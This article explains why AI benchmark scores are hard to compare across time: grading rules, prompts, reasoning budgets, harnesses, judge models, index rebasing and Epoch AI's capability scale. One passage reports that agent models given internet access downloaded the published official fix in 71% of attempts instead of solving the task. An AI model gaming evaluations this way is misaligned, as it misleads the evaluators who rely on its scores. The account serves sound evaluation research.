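|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 84.7 |
| MATH | 25.3 | 64.3 |
| MGSM | 56.1 | 87.1 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | 45.3 | 83.2 |

The two sets of results nearly agree on HumanEval, which is scored by running the code, but differ by 31 to 39 points on the three tests where a scoring program has to find a short answer in a longer response. GPT-Fathom scores DROP, for instance, by word overlap with the correct answer, so a correct but wordy response loses points. The prompts also differed, but gaps this large suggest that much of the apparent decline came from scoring that missed correct answers.

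Nobody seems to have regraded the stored MATH responses of the March and June versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, so the drop in the MATH score remains unexplained. The format of the answers is a plausible cause. On GSM8K, where GPT-Fathom's rule can fall back on any final number, the score dropped only from 78.2 to 76.3. On MATH, where the rule accepted only boxed answers, it dropped by 13 points or more. But MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, and a real loss of ability might show up there first.

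Such changes still happen without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

### How far prompts moved scores in 2023

GPT-Fathom also tested models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-4's score from 45.7 to 92.1 and the older code-davinci-002's from 18.3 to 60.2. Comparing code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting to GPT-4 without it would therefore put the older model 14.5 points ahead. On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting did not help GPT-4, which scored 83.7 without it and 82.2 with it.

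Even trivial changes to the prompt could affect scores. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2-70B scored 74.0 when "Answer:" came before each answer and 55.5 when the prompt used "Q:" and "A:". GPT-4 scored 92.0 and 92.3 with the same two prompts, so its lead over Llama 2-70B was about twice as large with the second.

The usual test conditions have since changed. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports that by early 2025 everyone was testing models without worked examples. Prompt wording has also become less of a problem, at least for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. One model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they varied when the settings stayed the same. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA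 scores closely match its independent runs. Larger differences now come from how long a model is allowed to think, the software around it and who grades the result.

### Thinking time and token limits

Current models reason before they answer without any special prompt, and developers let users choose how much. *Exstill* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. On its developer's coding benchmark, it scores 31.4% at high effort, writing about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, writing about 75,000.

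The benefit of thinking mode varies greatly between models. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran seven benchmarks on 44 pairs of set-ups, each pair differing only in whether thinking mode was on. Turning it on raised the average benchmark score by a median of 4.5 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. Scores fell in eight of the 44 pairs. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

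More thinking doesn't always improve accuracy, either. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that maximum reasoning effort lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5.2's accuracy on a coding benchmark.

Some of these losses come from limits on response length. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit gives no answer and scores zero. Yang and Armour's limits cut off 3% of responses with thinking off and 17% with thinking on. For the four Qwen set-ups with the largest losses, that share was between 25% and 62%. When Yang and Armour reran four models with limits above the usual 32,000 tokens, the models' scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit.

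Raising the limit on a model's thinking does not help if the model doesn't use the extra room. In *ReasonLab*, an eightfold increase in the thinking budget added only 0.5 to 2.1 points, and at a medium setting the models used 7% to 20% of it. By contrast, in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent up to 61,000 tokens thinking about a single question and reached its 64,000-token limit before it finished answering. The researchers ran it at medium effort instead, and it still beat both rival models running at high effort.

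*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of the limit by cutting off finished responses at different lengths. Accuracy fell for all six models, but at very different rates, so any single limit favours models that reason briefly.

### The software around the model

Many newer benchmarks give a model a job, such as fixing a bug in a program, and let it work through many steps. The model needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools, feeds back results and trims the history when it gets too long.

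On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Epoch AI found that changing the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a smaller version of the test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, argue that comparisons between harnesses usually lack a control. Scores vary even when the same model is run twice in the same harness, so a difference between harnesses has to be larger than that variation to show an effect. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated some runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest problems, switching the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the test in the same harness. On a larger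 set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

Each exception was specific to one model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness, which cut off its responses, than with the others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with one of the other harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows a similar pattern, in which the harness made little difference to the scores of two of its three models but lowered the third's by between 5.8 and 7.5 points.

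This evidence makes the older, larger numbers look less general, though chance can't explain a 34-point gap. Part of the gap may come from a poor connection between a harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han mention an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Small samples also make the effect of a harness harder to judge. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness shifted one model's score by four tasks out of 15, but rerunning another model with the same setup shifted its score by two.

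Access to tools can matter more than the harness. Liu and Han's early runs gave the models internet access, and in 71% of attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the website where the programmers had published it. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. With internet access, a leaderboard of the same name would have measured something quite different.

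### Who grades the answers

It is still difficult to read a model's answer correctly, particularly for small models. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) regraded stored responses from five models that can process images, using different rules. One benchmark asks whether a factory part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". When a response contains neither option, the benchmark's official grading program picks the one with the most similar spelling, so "The object is a nail" counts as "Yes", which happened to be correct.

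Pixtral-12B scores 65.6% under the official rule, but 44.4% under a strict rule that counts unclear answers as wrong. Three of the five models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Human readers judged that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of 110 unclear responses, yet the official rule marked 72% of them correct. The strict rule also made mistakes, because in 17% of these cases the model had given the right answer in words. GPT-Fathom also used a lenient rule. If it found no option in a multiple-choice response, it took the first character, so a response that began "A good question" would count as option A.

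A second language model can grade answers that no simple rule can handle, such as essays or mathematical proofs. *PRBench* (2025) compared model graders with human experts on legal and financial questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts, 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.535 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts.

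The grader's own settings can also affect scores. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), 72% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts were correct at minimal reasoning effort and 84% at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% even when it reasoned four times as long. If testers replace or upgrade the grader between two model generations, the newer model's score can change for that reason alone.

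### The same conditions or the best conditions?

Identical test conditions can suit one model better than another. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues could not get access to Anthropic's Claude 2, so they tested GPT-4 under the settings that Anthropic had used. On GSM8K, without worked examples, Claude 2 scored 88.0 and GPT-4 scored 83.9. With eight worked examples, GPT-4 scored 92.1. Even if nobody makes a mistake, Claude 2 leads when both models have to work without examples, and GPT-4 leads when each developer may report its preferred setting.

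The guessing-game study chose the best conditions for each model. It argues that giving every model the same number of tokens would force some into settings their developers never intended, and that the number of tokens a model needs is itself a result. Yang and Armour set a common limit because they wanted to know what a model achieves for a given amount of energy, and they treated finishing within the limit as part of the task. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes.

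Epoch AI warns that testers who tune conditions for each model may end up fitting the harness to the benchmark, and a developer with more staff can spend more time searching for a good set-up. It recommends using one standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

However, a model does not always score higher in its developer's own harness. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 programming tasks, and both scored 75.5% in a common harness. In their developers' harnesses, Sol scored 73.6% and Opus 5 scored 69.8%, so both scores fell and Sol led by almost four points.

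A company that wants to replace the model in its software needs to know how the new model performs under the old conditions. Someone who wants to know how far AI has advanced needs each model's best performance, including gains from tools and long reasoning that the older model could not use. Publishing both scores, with the settings, would serve both readers, and the gap between the scores would show how much the result depends on the set-up.

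Testers can do this only while the older model is still available. Once its developer withdraws it, nobody can search for a better prompt, so its score will always reflect the settings chosen at the time. If the responses were saved, testers can still correct the grading later, as Hasan and Lwowski did.

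## What happens to a trend when the tests in an index are replaced?

GPT-Fathom kept its tests fixed so that only the models changed, but an index that follows AI for years has to replace tests as they saturate. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index illustrates how this affects a trend. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, has published the index since January 2024 and keeps a public record of its revisions.

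### The index in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the index, 5.0.1. This version has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce reports and other files for long business projects |
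| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across several simulated apps |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do technical jobs by typing commands into a computer |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out research workflows in the same way |
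| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert-level academic questions |

Eight of the nine tests are scored as percentages, often under strict rules. On GDP.pdf, for example, an answer earns no credit unless it meets every criterion for its task. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index for correct answers and 5% for avoiding false ones.

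AA-Briefcase works differently because a business report has no single right answer. Language models compare two submissions for the same task and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these verdicts with a checklist score into an Elo rating, which like a chess rating depends on wins and losses against other players. It then converts the rating into a number that fits into a weighted mean:

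component = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting anchors the scale at 1000. Its component is therefore 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its total at a 15% weight. A model rated 1600 would get 8.25 points, and each additional 100 Elo would add 0.75 points.

An Elo rating can change when new opponents arrive, even if the model stays the same. To keep old totals from changing, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. As a result, the ratings of two models added months apart may be based on different opponents. Artificial Analysis also says it may change the reference values in the formula as models improve, which would shift the scale.

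In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Meta's Muse Ember at 36, the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum setting. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63, but that score comes from an earlier version of the index, 4.1.1, so the gap doesn't show how much better Opus 5 is.

### Ten months of replacements

The index changed fairly slowly at first. Versions 1.0 to 1.3 covered all of 2024, and version 2.0 lasted from February to August 2025. Version 2.1 then dropped two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and version 2.2 replaced it a day later. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

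Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index in January 2026. It dropped MMLU-Pro (a harder form of MMLU), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. By November, it had released eight more versions. The table traces all ten components of version 4.0.

| Component in January 2026 | What happened to it by November |
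|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | New version in June, left the index in October |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | Gave way to a banking test in June, which left in September |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Gave way to version 2.1 in June and version 4.0 in September |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | New grading limits in September, left in October |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | New version in September, left in October |
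| AA-Omniscience | New grader in August, new version with half as many questions in October |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Left in June |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gave way in October to HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of its questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Left in September |
| CritPt | Gave way in October to the hard subset of version 2 |

None of the ten appears unrevised in version 5.0.1. Four names remain (Terminal-Bench, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and, in a way, Humanity's Last Exam), but with different questions. None of the nine evaluations that Artificial Analysis listed for version 4.1.1 in August appears unrevised either, so the index scores a customer saw in August and November had no test in common.

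### Why not keep the old tests?

A saturated test adds almost the same amount to every leading model's total. If they all score between 95% and 97% on a test that counts for a tenth of an index, each gets between 9.5 and 9.7 points from it, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June for this reason. VentureBeat similarly describes the lower scores of version 4.0 as a recalibration to leave room for future improvement.

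The new tests leave more room for scores to rise. When Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond and added GDP.pdf in September, the leading model on GDP.pdf, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 33.2%.

In its announcement of version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives reasons besides saturation for changing the tests. It mentions realism and the need for private tests, which developers cannot easily train for. It says tests with private questions or answers rose from 40% of the index in version 4.2 to 45% in version 4.3. The weight of agent tasks also rose, from 25% of the total in January to 34% in June.

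These are good reasons for a buyer, who needs to compare the models on sale today. They are much weaker reasons for someone measuring how far AI has come since 2024, because that requires a fixed scale.

### The same model before and after

Rebasing means changing an index's tests, weights or scale so that old and new values are no longer directly comparable. In late 2025, Aigazine reported scores of 73 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, 73 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. Version 4.0 of the index gave the same models 50, 48 and 49, according to The Decoder's report on its launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, still ten points below the 2025 record, so a chart of the highest published scores would make AI appear to have got worse.

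Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* when they needed a measure of capability that meant the same thing from 2024 to 2026. They used archived copies of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard to compare the same models' scores before and after each rebasing. The median ratio of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. Even at a ratio of 0.88, an unchanged model would lose almost half its score after five rebasings (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53).

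A median doesn't show how unevenly a revision can affect models' scores. The June 2026 change from version 4.0 to 4.1 is an example. The old scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard dated 7 June. The new ones come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) launch announcement nine days later.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | New / old |
|---|---|---|---|
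| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 0.80 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by about four points before the revision and by ten after it. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to ahead of it. Small differences between the two sources, such as a model's reasoning setting, could explain a change of a point or so, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that more than doubles.

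Part of the change came from a single component. An April copy of an Artificial Analysis page listed GPT-5.5 at its highest setting with an Elo rating of 1777 on GDPval-AA, the best of any model. On the new version in June, its rating was 1531. Artificial Analysis had changed the rating scale by setting human experts at 1000, brought in new judges, and given the models more turns to work.

Counting models above a fixed score can mislead in the same way. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June. But the 7 June copy shows at least eight labs above 50. Artificial Analysis evidently used the version 4.1 scale for both dates, which is the right way to compare them. A reader comparing the scores published at the time would have concluded that the number of labs above 50 had fallen.

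Minor revisions change scores less. In August, version 4.1.1 replaced the graders for three tests and updated the banking test. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A few weeks earlier, the top three models had been within three points of one another.

### Chain linking, step by step

Chain linking joins the old and new parts of a series by using models tested on both versions of the index. Statistical offices do something similar with price indices when the basket of goods changes.

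Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on an index. The publisher then replaces some of the tests and reruns the same models, which now score 28, 42 and 56. A fourth model, released later, takes only the new version and scores 63. A plot of each model's first published score would show 40, 60, 80 and 63, which looks like a decline.

The ratio of new to old scores links the two series. It is 0.70 for each of the first three models (28/40, 42/60 and 56/80). Dividing the fourth model's new score by this ratio gives 63/0.70 = 90 on the old scale, so the spliced series is 40, 60, 80 and 90. This preserves the relative gain on the new version, where the fourth model scored 12.5% higher than the third.

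With many models and revisions, Zhang and colleagues used a regression that does all the linking at once:

log(score) = model effect + date effect

The date effect captures any change a revision makes to every model's score, and the model effect is the quality that remains. In the example, the date effect changes by the logarithm of 0.70, a decrease, when the new version arrives.

### Where the chain goes wrong

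The example works because all three ratios are the same, but in June they differed. One reason is that a revision often removes easy questions, which lowers weak models' scores by a larger proportion than strong models' scores. CritPt is a clear case. Its second version has 70 problems, and the hard subset leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A strong model that solved those 30 and 32 of the other 40 would score 89% on the full set and 80% on the subset, a ratio of 0.90. A weak model that solved 18 of the easy problems and two of the hard ones would drop from 29% to 5%, a ratio of about 0.18.

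How much of its old score a model kept depended on more than its overall strength. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest old score of the six models in the June table but kept a larger share of it than three of the others. Version 4.1 put more weight on agent tasks, so it probably favoured models that were good at those relative to their other skills. A single ratio therefore can't convert old scores to new ones accurately for every model.

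These errors compound because linking over several revisions multiplies the ratios. If each ratio is off by a random 3%, the errors partly cancel, and after five links the typical error is about 3% × √5, or 6.7%. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel. A ratio that is 5% too low for the best models at every revision would inflate their linked scores by 28% after five links, since 1.05⁵ is about 1.28. Adding more models to the comparison reduces the random error but not this bias.

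With real scores, linking across versions quickly becomes a problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August. If we ignore the small effect of version 4.1.1, dividing that score by 0.83, the median June ratio of the six models, gives 76 on the version 4.0 scale. Dividing again by 0.68, the median January ratio of the three models above, gives about 111 on the version 3.0 scale, which is impossible because version 3.0 averaged percentages and so had a maximum of 100. Linking through Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead gives about 99. That is possible, but it would require a nearly perfect score on every test in the old index, including Humanity's Last Exam, which seems unlikely for a model of August 2026.

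The old tests had a maximum score, but linking new tests to them can produce scores above that maximum. A linked score is therefore best read as relative progress on the tests in use at each stage, not as a prediction of what the model would have scored on the old tests.

Chaining does better at ranking models. The chained index of Zhang and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their preferred measure, which uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each test separately. This supports using a chained index to judge whether a 2026 model is better than a 2024 one, but it is weaker evidence that the index accurately measures the gap between them. A correlation over hundreds of models, from very weak to very strong, can also stay high even if the top five are in the wrong order.

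### Models that drop out

The safest alternative to linking is to run the old models on the new tests. Artificial Analysis does this for many models, so scores within one version of its index are comparable, even for models released before that version. But Zhang and colleagues found that developers withdraw commercial models a median of 16 months after release.

Replacing the tests leaves gaps in the record. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a researcher who maintains an online gallery of language models, added version 5.0 scores in November and marked models without one as "N/A", even if they had a score on version 4.3.2. He keeps the earlier totals in separate fields.

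Artificial Analysis still runs some of the tests it has dropped from its index, including GPQA Diamond and IFBench, on new models. This slightly reduces the loss of continuity, because readers can follow scores on those individual tests across revisions. However, Artificial Analysis dropped them because they barely distinguish the best models from one another.

### Can a saturated test still measure anything?

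Two models that both answer a question correctly may reach the answer in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October paper by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests whether that difference shows which model is more capable. If it does, an old test could stay in use even when its scores no longer distinguish between models.

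The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by half-year and used each group as a reference for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all got it right. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions to measure each model's true capability, then tested how well the method predicted it without using those questions.

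For the prediction, a language model acted as judge. It read two correct solutions to the same saturated question, including any visible reasoning, and said which came from the more capable model. It saw every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever solution came first. The researchers turned the verdicts into an estimate for the new model:

new model = reference model + ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)) / k

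Here n is the number of comparisons with one reference model, w is the number the new model won, and k is how strongly the judge's verdicts respond to real differences in capability. The researchers estimated k from pairs of reference models, whose capabilities they knew. If a new model wins 60 of 80 comparisons and k is 0.8, the formula places it 1.33 units above the reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over all reference models and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the reference group's mean.

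Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without the judge. When a judge rated one solution at a time, the error was 1.01. In one physics example, both solutions got a 6 out of 10 when rated separately, but when the judge saw them together, it preferred the stronger model's solution whichever came first.

The fivefold improvement is over a weak baseline, which assumes no progress and gives every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. Extending the recent trend would have been harder to beat. In coding, where the judge did best, its typical error was about 0.37 units (the square root of 0.14), while the best coding model in the sample improved by about 0.8 units between the two half-years. So the method can detect a step of that size, but it could not reliably rank models that are close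 together. In science and mathematics, its advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant.

The most serious failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the sample. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the others released at the same time. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for reasoning models only to 3.37. The judges had learned what capable work looked like from an older kind of model, and the reasoning models' work looked different. This is a problem for historical comparison because the index is meant to measure changes of this sort.

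Judges can also mistake thoroughness for ability. In the physics example, the stronger model's longer derivation contained an error, and the judge missed it in both orders. A developer could presumably train a model to write the kind of solution judges like. More comparisons don't fix this, and in at least one case they made the estimate worse.

Closed models add a practical difficulty because their developers usually hide the reasoning. On coding tasks, the judge still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study without seeing it. But the judge requires strong reference models whose capabilities are measured on questions that are still hard for them, so people have to keep writing harder tests.

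## How can models that took different tests be placed on one scale?

Chain linking uses a single ratio to convert a model's total from one version of an index to the next, which doesn't work well when a revision lowers weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. Epoch AI's method instead uses results from individual benchmarks to place every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI published the method in November 2025 in a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote. Epoch AI now uses an updated version for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

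### One formula for models and tests

The method predicts each benchmark score from three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

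A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models well when they are close to its difficulty and poorly otherwise. According to *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, the slope depends on the mix of questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark is sensitive within a narrow range. If their difficulty varies a lot, it covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

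The researchers collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. It used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The typical gap was about ten percentage points. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores.

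The formula resembles item response theory (IRT), which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Standard IRT uses results for individual questions to estimate the chance that a student answers each one correctly. Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Each model's results on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions are reduced to one number. Epoch AI can therefore include many more benchmarks, but two models that score 60% on MMLU look identical on that benchmark even if they got different questions right.

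### Where zero is and how long a unit is

Epoch AI has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, because the scores alone don't determine them. If every capability and difficulty rose by 5, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would not change the predictions either.

The paper fixes its scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. One unit corresponds to about 24 points on the ECI, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Zero is an arbitrary point on both scales, as it is in Celsius, so a model with 150 points isn't 15% more capable than one with 130.

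### Linking two models through a third

A small example shows how the method compares models that share no test. Suppose all slopes are 1. Solving the formula for the difference between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

Models A and C both scored 73%, but A took only an easy test and C took only a hard one. Model B took both tests, scoring 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

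If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, A's score places it at ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, and B's score places it at 2.9. B scored 27% on the hard test, so B is 1.0 below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 3.9. C is 1.0 above the hard test, at 4.9, or about 3.9 units above A.

The size of the gap depends heavily on B's score on the easy test, which is close to the ceiling.

| B's score on the easy test | Gap between A and C |
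|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 3.9 |
| 97% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 5.6 |

On a test of 200 questions, B could go from 95% to 97% by getting four more right, and the standard error of its score is about 1.5 points. Yet those four answers would raise the estimated ability of C, which never took the easy test, by half a unit on the paper's scale, about as much as the best models gain in a year. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the estimates. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 97%, and the formula underestimates its ability.

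A test links models much more reliably when they score near the middle of its range, because small differences in score matter less there. One percentage point moves a model about 0.04 units along the common scale at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.5 at 98%.

A real fit has many models in B's position, so some of the chance variation averages out. Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new model assumes that scores vary around the prediction with

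standard deviation = 2v√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the predicted score and v is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If that noise is 10 points, it shrinks to 4.4 points at 95%. Gains shrink even faster near the ceiling, so a score of 95% carries only about a fifth as much information about capability as a score of 50%. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model.

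These rules limit the harm a nearly saturated link can do, but the distance between two tests on the scale will remain uncertain if every model that took both is close to the ceiling of the older test.

### How fast the best models have improved

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new capability record when they came out, using data from 2023 onwards. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate does not seem to depend on a few benchmarks. When the researchers repeatedly left out some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

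With the older data included, the scale also lets us compare GPT generations. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about one unit, compared with 0.6 for the step before it. Many users thought the later step was smaller, and Epoch AI suggests this was because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also warns that the values for early models are unreliable. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it says it left models from before 2023 out of the public index because data on them is sparse.

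The paper extended its trend to about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 192 ECI points. At 24 points per unit, the trend's 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. As an early check, the table starts from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 and compares that rate with the values Epoch AI listed in summer 2026.

| Model | Released | Expected from the trend | Listed ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 154.7 |
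| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 161.0 |

The agreement is good, but the listed values are far less precise than they look. For example, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. The comparison also tests only ten months of a three-year forecast, and the list predates GPT-6.

Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI has not needed a new set of tests so far. The paper used 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number as 41 in June 2026. At launch, the index included old, saturated tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande because they help place older models. These tests do not compress the scores of new models as they would in an average.

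### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A single straight line can't show a change of pace, so Epoch AI also fitted two lines joined at a breakpoint. The fitting program placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterward. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' threshold of a doubling.

In simulated data with known capabilities, the procedure typically detected an acceleration within two to three months when the speed of progress doubled for all models. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that had none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered.

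Such a high false-positive rate makes an alarm weak evidence. If a doubling and steady progress seem equally likely beforehand, and the procedure catches every real doubling, an alarm raises the probability of a doubling from 50% to only about 72% (1/1.38). Epoch AI recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The slower line before April 2024 is also based on few records. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

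Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examines four measures, including the ECI, and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that most of the available tests cover programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a different explanation for the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If a suite shifts towards what the newest models do best, their general capability will seem to rise faster than it really does. The essay reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, which fits this explanation. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a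 shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

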